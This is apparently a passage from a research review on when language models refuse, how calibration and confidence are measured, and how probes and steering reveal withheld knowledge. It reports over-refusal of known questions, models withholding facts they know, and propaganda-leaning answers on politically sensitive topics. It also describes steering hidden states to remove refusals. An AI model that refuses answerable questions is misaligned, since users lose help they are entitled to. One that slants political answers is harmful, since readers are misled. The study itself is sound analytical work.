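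| Model and setting | Known questions declined | Known questions answered wrongly | Correct answers plus proper refusals, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no documents | 0% | 21.7% | 42.7% |
| R-Tuning, no documents | 10.5% | 33.6% | 45.7% |
| Original, irrelevant documents | 35.5% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| R-Tuning, irrelevant documents | 67.8% | 18.4% | 45.7% |

Without documents, the share of known questions that the model answered correctly fell from 78% to 56%. The overall score still rose, because declining a question the model could not have answered also counts toward it. Fewer than half of the lost correct answers became refusals, and the rest became errors. R-Tuning therefore lowered both the attempt probability and the model's accuracy when it tried to answer. With irrelevant documents, the model declined two-thirds of the questions it should have answered.

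Over-refusal isn't inevitable. Zhou and colleagues also trained versions of the model on questions accompanied by documents. One version saw only unhelpful documents in training and learned to answer or decline according to what it already knew. It declined 27.0% of known questions in the irrelevant-document test. Versions trained to always give the correct answer declined no known questions, but they also stopped declining questions they couldn't answer.

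### Measuring whether refusals fall on the right questions

We can't tell whether a low refusal rate is better than a high one without knowing which questions the model declines. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation, across questions, between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. A score of 1 means that the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and a score of 0 means that there is no such relation.

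Measuring both probabilities directly would take many replies to every question. Pan and colleagues instead run the test twice. In the first run the model may decline. In the second, they ask only the questions it declined, with instructions that require an answer. Every question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model declined it and whether its answer was wrong. A statistical model treats each yes-or-no result as a hidden, normally distributed score that did or did not cross a threshold. It finds the correlation ρ between the two hidden scores that best fits the four counts, and converts it into the index:

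Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it answered all 100. If 25 of the wrong answers would be to questions it declined, its refusals are no better than random and the index is 0. If 40 of them would be, ρ is 0.81 and the index is 0.80.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models and, for five of them, varied the instructions to encourage more or fewer refusals. The index changed much less than the usual scores. Its standard deviation across the instructions averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy among attempted answers and 39% for the refusal rate. Telling a model to be cautious therefore mostly made it decline more questions, without making it better at choosing which ones to decline. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, as its index had a standard deviation of 23% of the mean.

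Accuracy explained only about 24% of the differences between models' index scores, so a model can be accurate and still decline the wrong questions. Claude models scored highest. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, but 0.32 when the prompt included a passage without the answer and 0.24 when it included contradictory passages.

The index is based on the assumption that a model declines because it is unsure. If a model declines political questions whose answers it knows, its index falls even if it judges its own knowledge perfectly. Researchers who suspect a policy of declining political questions should therefore calculate the index separately for these and for ordinary questions of similar difficulty. A much lower index on the political questions, with mostly correct answers in the second run, would suggest a policy rather than ignorance.

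### Familiar names and the default reply

Interpretability studies have looked for the computation that determines whether a model attempts an answer. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a list of thousands. Researchers call these vectors features and can often link one to a recognisable property of the text.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports features that separate names a model recognises, such as those of athletes or films, from names it doesn't. When the experimenters strengthened the "unknown" features, the chat model declined questions about people and films it would normally recognise. When they strengthened the "known" features, it made up details about unfamiliar ones instead of declining. The experimenters had found these features in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have linked refusal to a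 recognition mechanism that pretraining had already produced. The features also disrupted the attention components that normally carry facts about the subject to the end of the prompt, so they affect the recall of facts as well as whether the model answers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities inhibit this default. Anthropic, Claude's developer, described the default as counter-intuitive. The mechanism also suggests that a confident error can arise when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the fact in question.

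Other models may attempt an answer by default. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ends. All 147 refusals concerned the later events. The model never declined an obscure older question, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei found features associated with refusals but none that marked wrong answers as a group. He concludes that this model attempts an answer by default, and that its usual process produces an invented answer when the fact is missing. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the later questions it failed to answer correctly.

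Whether a model attempts or declines to answer by default probably depends on post-training, since these models were all pretrained in broadly the same way. This default affects how to interpret a refusal. If Qwen3-1.7B attempts nearly everything by default but declines a question about an old, well-documented event, ignorance is an unlikely reason. In a model that declines by default, the same refusal could just mean that the name was unfamiliar. The larger Qwen3 models may have a different default from Qwen3-1.7B.

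### One direction for two kinds of refusal

Refusing harmful requests seems to involve surprisingly little of a model. Itai and colleagues summarise a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction in the hidden states mediates much of this behaviour.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether refusals for lack of knowledge use the same direction. They wrote 213 groups of four closely matched questions. In one template, a user asks how to find a phone number. One version names a fictional target, so the model can't know the answer, and another names a real but sensitive one, so the model shouldn't give it. The other two are controls that replace these targets with ones the model can help with.

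Existing chatbots learn the two kinds of refusal from different and often undisclosed data, which could create or hide a difference between them. Son and colleagues therefore also trained their own versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals. Training in the reverse order produced many safety refusals but substantially reduced the models' general ability and the number of correct factual answers.

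For each of the two kinds of refusal, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between the hidden states for the refused questions and those for the controls. They compared the two directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layer where the directions were most alike, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, the three originals and the three retrained versions. They also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction, but this adds no evidence because the figure is always √((1 + c)/2) for a cosine of c. It would be 0.71 even if the two directions were perpendicular.

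Son and colleagues then trained a probe to separate one kind of refused question from its controls and tested it on the other kind. A probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge questions with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal diverged sharply in the final layers. There, the direction they shared favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between them separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

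The asymmetry may have a simpler cause. The knowledge questions all name something fictional or unsupported, so a probe could separate them from their controls by detecting unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help with safety questions about real targets. The asymmetry also appears from the early layers onwards, so it doesn't by itself support the idea that the models first commit to declining and then explain why. The evidence for a shared component is stronger, because adding either direction to the hidden states generally made the models decline more harmless control questions of both kinds. Itai and colleagues found similar crossover effects in Qwen3-4B, and included ambiguity as a third reason to decline.

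With a shared component, training to reduce political refusals could also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. The true political answers would become more probable, but so would invented answers to questions about things that don't exist. Researchers can check for this by asking about *Starlight Reverie* before and after the training. If the model declined before and names an author afterward, at least part of the change is a general increase in its tendency to answer.

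### Knowing the letter and declining the question

Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two forms of the same questions, taken from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In the open form, a model wrote its own reply and could decline. In the multiple-choice form, it had to choose one of four letters.

The models almost never declined in the multiple-choice form. They chose the right letter about as often for questions they mostly declined in open form as for questions they never declined. For questions that Llama mostly declined in open form, the internal signal associated with refusal was about three times weaker in the multiple-choice version. The evidence from Qwen was weaker, partly because only about 1% of its open replies were refusals, compared with about 10% of Llama's.

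Recognising the right option among four is easier than producing it, and guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Still, if the models had declined because they lacked the answers, they should have chosen the right letter less often on those questions. The scores show that the models knew answers they withheld in their open replies, but they don't measure how often a model would decline if a person asked the question directly.

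Comparing the log-probabilities of listed answers is also a forced choice. If a model declines to answer a political question but ranks the true answer first, it probably already contains the fact, and later training that makes it give that answer may not have taught it anything new. Researchers who patch hidden states to recover withheld answers also have to distinguish between a model that lacks a fact and one that declines to give it.

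### When "wrong" and "declined" share a label

Marking each reply only as correct or incorrect also hides the difference between not knowing an answer and declining to give it. Of the 784 questions Kazei put to Qwen3-1.7B, the model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. A grader that looked only for the right answer would count the wrong answers and refusals together as 549 failures, or 70%. The model's accuracy is 30% over all questions and 37% over those it attempted, so the first figure can change just because the model declines more or less often.

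Once the labels are merged, the model's confidence in its text can't separate them. Refusals are fluent, formulaic sentences, so their tokens tend to be probable. The most confident wrong answers had an average probability of about 95% per token. Overall, correct answers averaged only slightly higher than incorrect ones, at about 90% against 86%.

Labelling refusals as incorrect answers can also make a probe's results misleading. Kazei trained probes to predict from the hidden state, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be correct. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best prediction from the question's wording by 24.9 percentage points. But Llama had declined 62.9% of these questions, and the refusals were labelled "incorrect", so the probe might only have detected that the model was about to decline.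 When Kazei removed the refusals, the advantage was still 20.8 points, so most of it concerned correctness. Qwen3-1.7B declined only 1.7% of the same questions, so without separate labels, part of the gap between the two models could have come from their different refusal rates.

Labelling refusals and wrong answers separately also shows what a model does when it stops declining. Kazei shifted Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states away from refusal on 30 questions that it had declined. At the largest shift, 23 of the replies were wrong answers and five were still refusals, so at most two were correct. In the multiple-choice result from Epifantsev and colleagues, by contrast, the models usually had the knowledge they withheld. Much of the difference comes from the questions, because Kazei's were mostly about events that the model had had no chance to learn about. If replies had been labelled only as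 correct or incorrect, the 23 would have counted as incorrect both before and after the shift, hiding the change from declining to inventing an answer.

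## Calibration: changing confidence without changing knowledge

Training can rescale a model's confidence without teaching it anything. To identify such a change, researchers measure both calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right) and discrimination (whether it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones).

### Calibration error

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 70 of them are right. It is overconfident by 0.2. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

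ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. All 100 answers are in the same bin, so the ECE is 0.2. Lowering every confidence to 0.7 reduces the ECE to zero and changes no answer. If each question had two one-token options, a temperature of 2.6 would do this by dividing the log odds by 2.6, from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

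A model can have an ECE of zero even if it can't tell which answers are correct. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but its answers are no better than random guesses. When the researchers trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, it ended up close to this, with an accuracy of 25%.

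### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Srey and colleagues used AUROC to compare true and false statements. For a model's own answers, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, all 100 answers have the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5 before and after the correction.

Suppose another model also gets 70 of 100 questions right, but gives a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones, and 0.6 to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.76 and its ECE is 0.11. Changing the 0.9s to 0.8 and the 0.6s to 0.3 lowers the ECE to 0.05 but leaves the AUROC at 0.76, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

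Psychologists make the same distinction when they study how well people judge their own performance. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call a person's general level of confidence "bias" and their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones "sensitivity". A shy person might rate every judgement as a guess without being any worse at the task. A pure calibration change affects only bias, so the model gives the same answers in the same order of confidence, but at a different level of confidence. Fleming and Lau also warn that AUROC tends to be higher on easy tasks. Teaching a model new facts may therefore change its AUROC, so researchers should report accuracy alongside it.

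Changing the temperature can change which questions a model is most confident about, even though it cannot change which one-token answer ranks first on each question. Suppose a model's probabilities for four options are 0.48, 0.47, 0.03 and 0.02 on one question, and 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18 on another. The model is slightly more confident on the first question. Halving the temperature raises its top answer to only 0.51 on the first question, but to 0.69 on the second. Temperature scales all log-probability margins between one-token answers by the same factor, so it does not change how questions rank by margin.

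The effect is larger when the model writes new answers at each temperature. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 8,000 factual questions. On one question set, raising the temperature of the base version of Llama-3-8B from 0.1 to 2.0 increased AUROC from 0.75 to 0.86 but reduced accuracy from 59% to 34%. A rise in AUROC is therefore not evidence that a model knows more.

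Cacioli also compared the base model with its instruction-tuned version and concluded that tuning mainly changed bias. The comparison suggests this but doesn't establish that sensitivity stayed the same. Sensitivity was 1.45 in the base model and 1.39 in the tuned one by a measure that assumes bell-shaped distributions, but AUROC, which doesn't, fell from 0.84 to 0.77. The automatic grader also marked about 30% of correct answers wrong, partly because the replies were long, and these errors could affect the two models differently.

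### Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers

Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least three ways. They take the probability of the answer's tokens, ask the model how sure it is, or sample many replies and count how often the most common answer occurs.

Training can change the probability of a particular string, the probability of the answer it expresses, or the model's stated confidence without changing the other two. Suppose a model replies "Canberra" 45% of the time, "It's Canberra" 45% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. Training on one-word answers could double the probability of the string "Canberra" to 90%, while the share of replies that name Canberra stays at 90%. Training on replies that end with "I'm certain" could raise the model's stated confidence without changing how often it names each city.

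In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared these measures on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The oracles had to name a secret word that the other model had learned but never wrote. In one pair of replies, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, but over 20 samples the right answer came up 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%. Stated confidence was not a useful guide to correctness in any of the four oracles. The answer's token probability, once rescaled on labelled examples, was about as well calibrated as agreement among samples and needed only one reply.

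A model's confidence in an answer can even depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models an identically worded answer either as their own earlier reply or as one written by the user, then asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was 18 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answer when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose a label such as "very high".

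A third measure in that study was P(True), the probability the model gives to the token "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. For Qwen3 4B, P(True) was 16 points higher for the model's own answers, yet the ECE differed by only 0.002. A shift from too little confidence to too much can leave the ECE almost unchanged, so a stable ECE doesn't mean confidence has stayed the same.

### The effect of post-training

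The concern that post-training harms calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match much worse. Across a range of multiple-choice exams, the pretrained and post-trained models did equally well on average, so post-training changed confidence without much effect on how many answers were right.

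Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU with six newer models. They scored the models' confidence in all four options, not only the chosen one. The table gives the ECE of each base model, then that of its instruction-tuned version in chat format.

| Model | Option's token probability | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.44 |
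| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.68 | 0.36 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.02 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.35 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.46 |

Calibration error rose in every case, but by very different amounts. In Qwen3 4B, it grew by 0.20 for token probabilities and by only 0.05 for P(True). Most of the increase came from instruction tuning itself, which added 0.13 on average to the ECE for token probabilities. The chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy rose by about five points over the two steps.

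The base Gemma 3 4B model was well calibrated on P(True), with a calibration error of 0.02, mainly because it hardly distinguished right options from wrong ones. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.1875 that a model would score by giving every option 25%.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) also compares base and post-trained Qwen3 models, but it reports better calibration (lower ECE) and higher AUROC after post-training, at every size and with all three of its confidence measures. Since the two papers disagree about the same family of models, the direction of the effect probably depends on the questions, the prompts and the way of computing confidence. To know how a particular training step changed a model's confidence, one has to measure it on that model.

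There are reasons to expect some harm, though. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) measures confidence by sampling answers and grouping those with the same meaning. If a base model were right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its samples agree, it could lower its pretraining loss by giving the majority answer slightly less probability on all such questions. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They were less reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step, where the model may not be able to predict its answer before reaching it.

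Preference training gives a model no incentive to match frequencies. Xiao and colleagues describe how a model can come to favour the preferred response more strongly than people do. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, the model may move nearly all the probability to it. This tendency can carry over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one letter whether or not it is right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), common benchmarks also encourage confident guessing, because "I don't know" earns no points while a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average.

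Developers can often repair calibration afterwards. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does it without changing any of the model's parameters, by using the pretrained version as a guide. Xiao and colleagues compared two other repairs on four preference-trained models, using multiple-choice questions. One was a single temperature, chosen to minimise ECE on separate questions. The other was fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with correct answers. These are the ECE figures for the chosen answer, on new questions from the same sources:

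| Model | After preference training | With one temperature | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Scaling with a single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error without changing accuracy. Fine-tuning removed more, but it also raised accuracy by one to four points, so it changed more than calibration. A variant that also trained on the text of the questions improved calibration too, but it changed the answers substantially, raising the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83%.

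### A thousand edits to Qwen2.5

Knowledge editing can also change a model's confidence on facts that nobody edited. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one set with MEMIT and another with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. He then tested the model on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the original model had answered confidently and correctly.

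In each test, a passage came before the question. It agreed with the model's original answer, reported a genuine update, made a plain false claim, or made a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. Anand measured how strongly the model preferred the competing answer to the one it remembered:

log odds = log P(competing answer) − log P(remembered answer)

Both answers stayed fixed, so differences in their wording could not explain a change between the original and the edited model.

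Anand also tested selective prediction, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough. Its confidence is the absolute value of the log odds. The experimenter adds decisions one at a time, from most to least confident, and records the error rate among the decisions included so far. The average of these rates is roughly the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). If four decisions are right, right, wrong and wrong, in that order, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.21. If the order is wrong, right, right, wrong, the average is 0.58, although half the decisions are wrong in both cases.

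| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Spread of log odds (original = 1) | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 LoRA edits | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the log odds when the passage makes a plain false claim. The LoRA edits reduced it by 36%, while MMLU accuracy stayed the same to four decimal places. ECE on MMLU did not reveal the damage either, moving only from 0.296 to 0.299. The random noise changed the weights by as much as an edit did but had little effect.

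The edits must have altered which decisions the model was most confident about, because AURC rose by 0.107. A rise in temperature could explain the 36% fall in spread but not the change in AURC, since multiplying all the log odds by 0.64 would leave the decisions in the same order of confidence. The direction of the changes is also evidence against a simple rescaling. The LoRA edits typically moved the log odds by 8.5 towards the remembered answer, and the MEMIT edits by 1.7 towards the competing one. If both methods had just multiplied the same starting values by about 0.63, they would have moved them in the same direction.

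Two points weaken the LoRA result. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, tripled, so the model was more damaged than its exam score alone would indicate. Random noise strong enough to raise perplexity to 26 also increased AURC by 0.088, about four-fifths as much as the LoRA edits, although it cut MMLU accuracy to 37%. MEMIT provides stronger evidence because it worsened AURC by a similar amount while raising perplexity only a little. Anand also lists a control that adjusts the original model's temperature to match the edited model's confidence, but reports no result for it. That control would be useful because applying temperature at each token does not simply multiply the log odds of longer answers.

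The damage also showed up when the model wrote its own answers. Anand gave it three retrieved documents for each question, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59% in the original model to 47% after the LoRA edits and 45% after the MEMIT edits. On Mistral-7B, the rise in AURC after LoRA editing varied from 0.05 to 0.15 depending only on the order of the edits, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study shows that editing changed how the model weighs its stored knowledge against the documents it is given, but not that the model lost the 174 facts.

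### Fitting one temperature

To test whether rescaled confidence explains a shift in log-probabilities, a researcher can fit a single temperature on some questions and apply it to others. The fitting questions should be ones that the training did not target. Let m be the margin between the true answer and its rival before training, m′ the margin afterwards, and β the inverse of the temperature. For one-token answers, the best-fitting value is

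β = Σ m m′ / Σ m²

The researcher then multiplies the old margins on the target questions by β and compares the results with the new margins:

share explained = 1 − Σ (m′ − βm)² / Σ (m′ − m)²

The share is 1 when one temperature accounts for the whole shift, and 0 when that temperature predicts the new margins no better than assuming no change. For longer answers, the researcher has to rescore the answers with the original model at the fitted temperature instead of multiplying the original margins.

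Suppose the fitting questions give β = 0.5, and there are three target questions:

| Margin before | Predicted margin | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The temperature explains 79% of the shift but not the ranking flip on the third question. Even when temperature explains most of a shift, the unexplained part can include the few changes that matter most, so researchers should list the flips separately.

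A remainder shows that the training did more than rescale confidence uniformly, but not that the model learned a fact. A new preference between two known answers, a refusal policy aimed at one of them, or general damage like that in Anand's edited models would also leave a remainder.

The training may also have rescaled confidence by different amounts on different subjects. Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature for Olmo 2 on three sets of questions. This temperature removed 57% of the calibration error on new questions from those sets, but only 12% on a set of science questions from elsewhere. The questions used to fit the temperature should therefore resemble the target questions in subject, format and answer length. For a claim about political facts, they should be political questions whose answers the training had no reason to change.

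## Probes and interventions that separate the explanations

Even when rescaled confidence doesn't explain a ranking flip, the margin can't show whether the model learned the fact or only changed its preference. To test this, researchers read the model's hidden states with a probe, change those states to see whether the answer changes, or repeat the training on facts the model cannot have known.

### How a linear probe works

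To train a linear probe, a researcher runs many texts through a model whose parameters stay fixed, records one hidden state for each text, and gives each text a label, such as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Training then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is positive when the hidden state h comes from a true statement and negative when it comes from a false one. For example, if h is (2, 1), the weights are (1, −1) and b is −0.5, the score is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the probe classifies the statement as true.

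A probe can be highly accurate because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the model represents the labels. A hidden state for "Canberra" identifies the word, so a probe with enough labelled examples could memorise which cities are capitals even if the model had never learned to connect them with countries. The probe can also detect information in the hidden state that has no effect on the model's output.

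Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to label the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same probes on a control task in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. Since nobody had trained ELMo on the random labels, the probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

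| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large network can memorise almost any labelling, so we learn much less about ELMo from its success. Which layer looks best can also depend on whether we compare accuracy or selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

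Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74% on random labels and so appeared to be the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. A hidden state that clearly identifies a word makes any label attached to that word easier to learn.

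A control is most useful when the probe can exploit the same shortcut in it as in the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For factual statements, a likely shortcut is how famous the subject is, so a researcher could shuffle the true and false labels among statements about equally famous subjects.

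### Political sensitivity in nine models

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, by Greg Frank, applies these ideas to political censorship. Frank wrote 24 questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and paired each with a question about something else. He then trained linear probes to separate the two groups in nine models with public weights, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenBMB and Microsoft. The probes classified all 48 training prompts correctly in every model and at every layer he tested.

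This result is almost no evidence about censorship. Probes in Qwen3-8B also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology. When Frank shuffled the political labels at random 200 times, the probes still reached 100% on their training prompts at nearly every layer. This is possible because hidden states have so many dimensions. A straight line can separate any three points in a plane, however we label them, unless the points lie on one line. With more dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for more points. A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can usually split up to 4,097 points in any way, far more than the 48 prompts used here.

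Testing the probe on new prompts is more informative. With shuffled labels, accuracy on these prompts fell to about 50%, or chance. With the real labels, it was between 73% and 100% in the eight models tested this way. Frank also trained the probes on five of the six subjects and tested them on the sixth. At the best layer of each model, average accuracy was between 94% and 100%, so a probe trained on the other five subjects, including Tibet and Hong Kong, could usually classify questions about Tiananmen as sensitive.

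However, Frank chose the best layer after seeing these results. Averaging over a fixed range of layers made little difference in six models, but lowered GLM-4 from 95% to 79% and Phi-4-mini from 99% to 83%. The sizes of the test groups are also uncertain, because those he lists add up to 24 prompts instead of 48, and a score such as 94% on Tiananmen is impossible with the eight prompts listed for it. The sensitive questions are all about China, so the probe may only detect China rather than political sensitivity. Ruling this out would require control questions about uncontroversial Chinese subjects, such as rivers or food.

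Frank next weakened the pattern associated with political sensitivity in the hidden states of four models while they ran. He reports that this removed refusals and yielded accurate answers in GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The improvement was small because these models rarely refused the questions in English even without the change. Among 32 replies from the three models, the number that a human rater judged accurate rose from 15 to 17, and the number judged evasive fell from 6 to 4. Weakening unrelated patterns, such as formality, did not remove refusals in the same way.

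In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of intervention made the model give false accounts of historical events, such as replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Of 96 replies, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date and 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's representation of political sensitivity is entangled with the facts. Some of the replies came from interventions strong enough to make the text incoherent, so general damage may explain part of the failure. Either way, the experiment cannot show whether Qwen3-8B had learned the facts, because damaging a learned fact produces the same wrong answers as never having learned it.

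The study's strongest evidence of withheld knowledge came from comparing a model's answers in English and Chinese, without a probe or an intervention. GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused to answer about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Its English answers show that it had the facts it withheld in Chinese.

Frank also asked each model 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated every answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). In Alibaba's Qwen family, refusals rose and then disappeared, while the steering score rose to its maximum:

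| Model | Release | Refusals, out of 16 | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. The contrast is large enough to take seriously, but the exact scores are unreliable. On a related task, Gemini labelled 43 of 96 replies as evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of them. The small number of questions also makes the scores less reliable. In a separate survey of 46 models, Kimi-K2's refusal gap between Chinese and Western subjects shrank from 88 points with eight prompts to 9 points with 32.

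### Sensitivity, truth and the right answer

Frank's probes detect whether a question is politically sensitive. A model can recognise a sensitive question without knowing its answer. Other probes are needed to test whether the model can tell true claims from false ones, or whether it knows the right answer to a particular question.

| What the probe detects | What it trains on | What success on new examples supports |
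|---|---|---|
| Topic sensitivity | Sensitive and ordinary questions | The model represents the two kinds of question differently |
| Truth of a claim | True and false statements on many subjects | The model represents true and false statements differently |
| The specific answer | Right and wrong answers to the same questions | The model represents the right answer differently from its rivals |

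A probe for truth can succeed even when the model doesn't know the right answer. Suppose a model has never learned who wrote an obscure novel. If someone suggests Jane Austen or Charles Dickens, the model's hidden states may encode doubt, and a probe that responds to doubt would correctly classify both claims as false. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues point out that such a probe may detect the model's uncertainty instead of its factual knowledge, so they compare the right answer with many wrong answers to the same question.

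They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and product manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model, had a second model mark them right or wrong, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, using one right and one wrong answer to each. They compared the probe with three scores from the model's output: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct.

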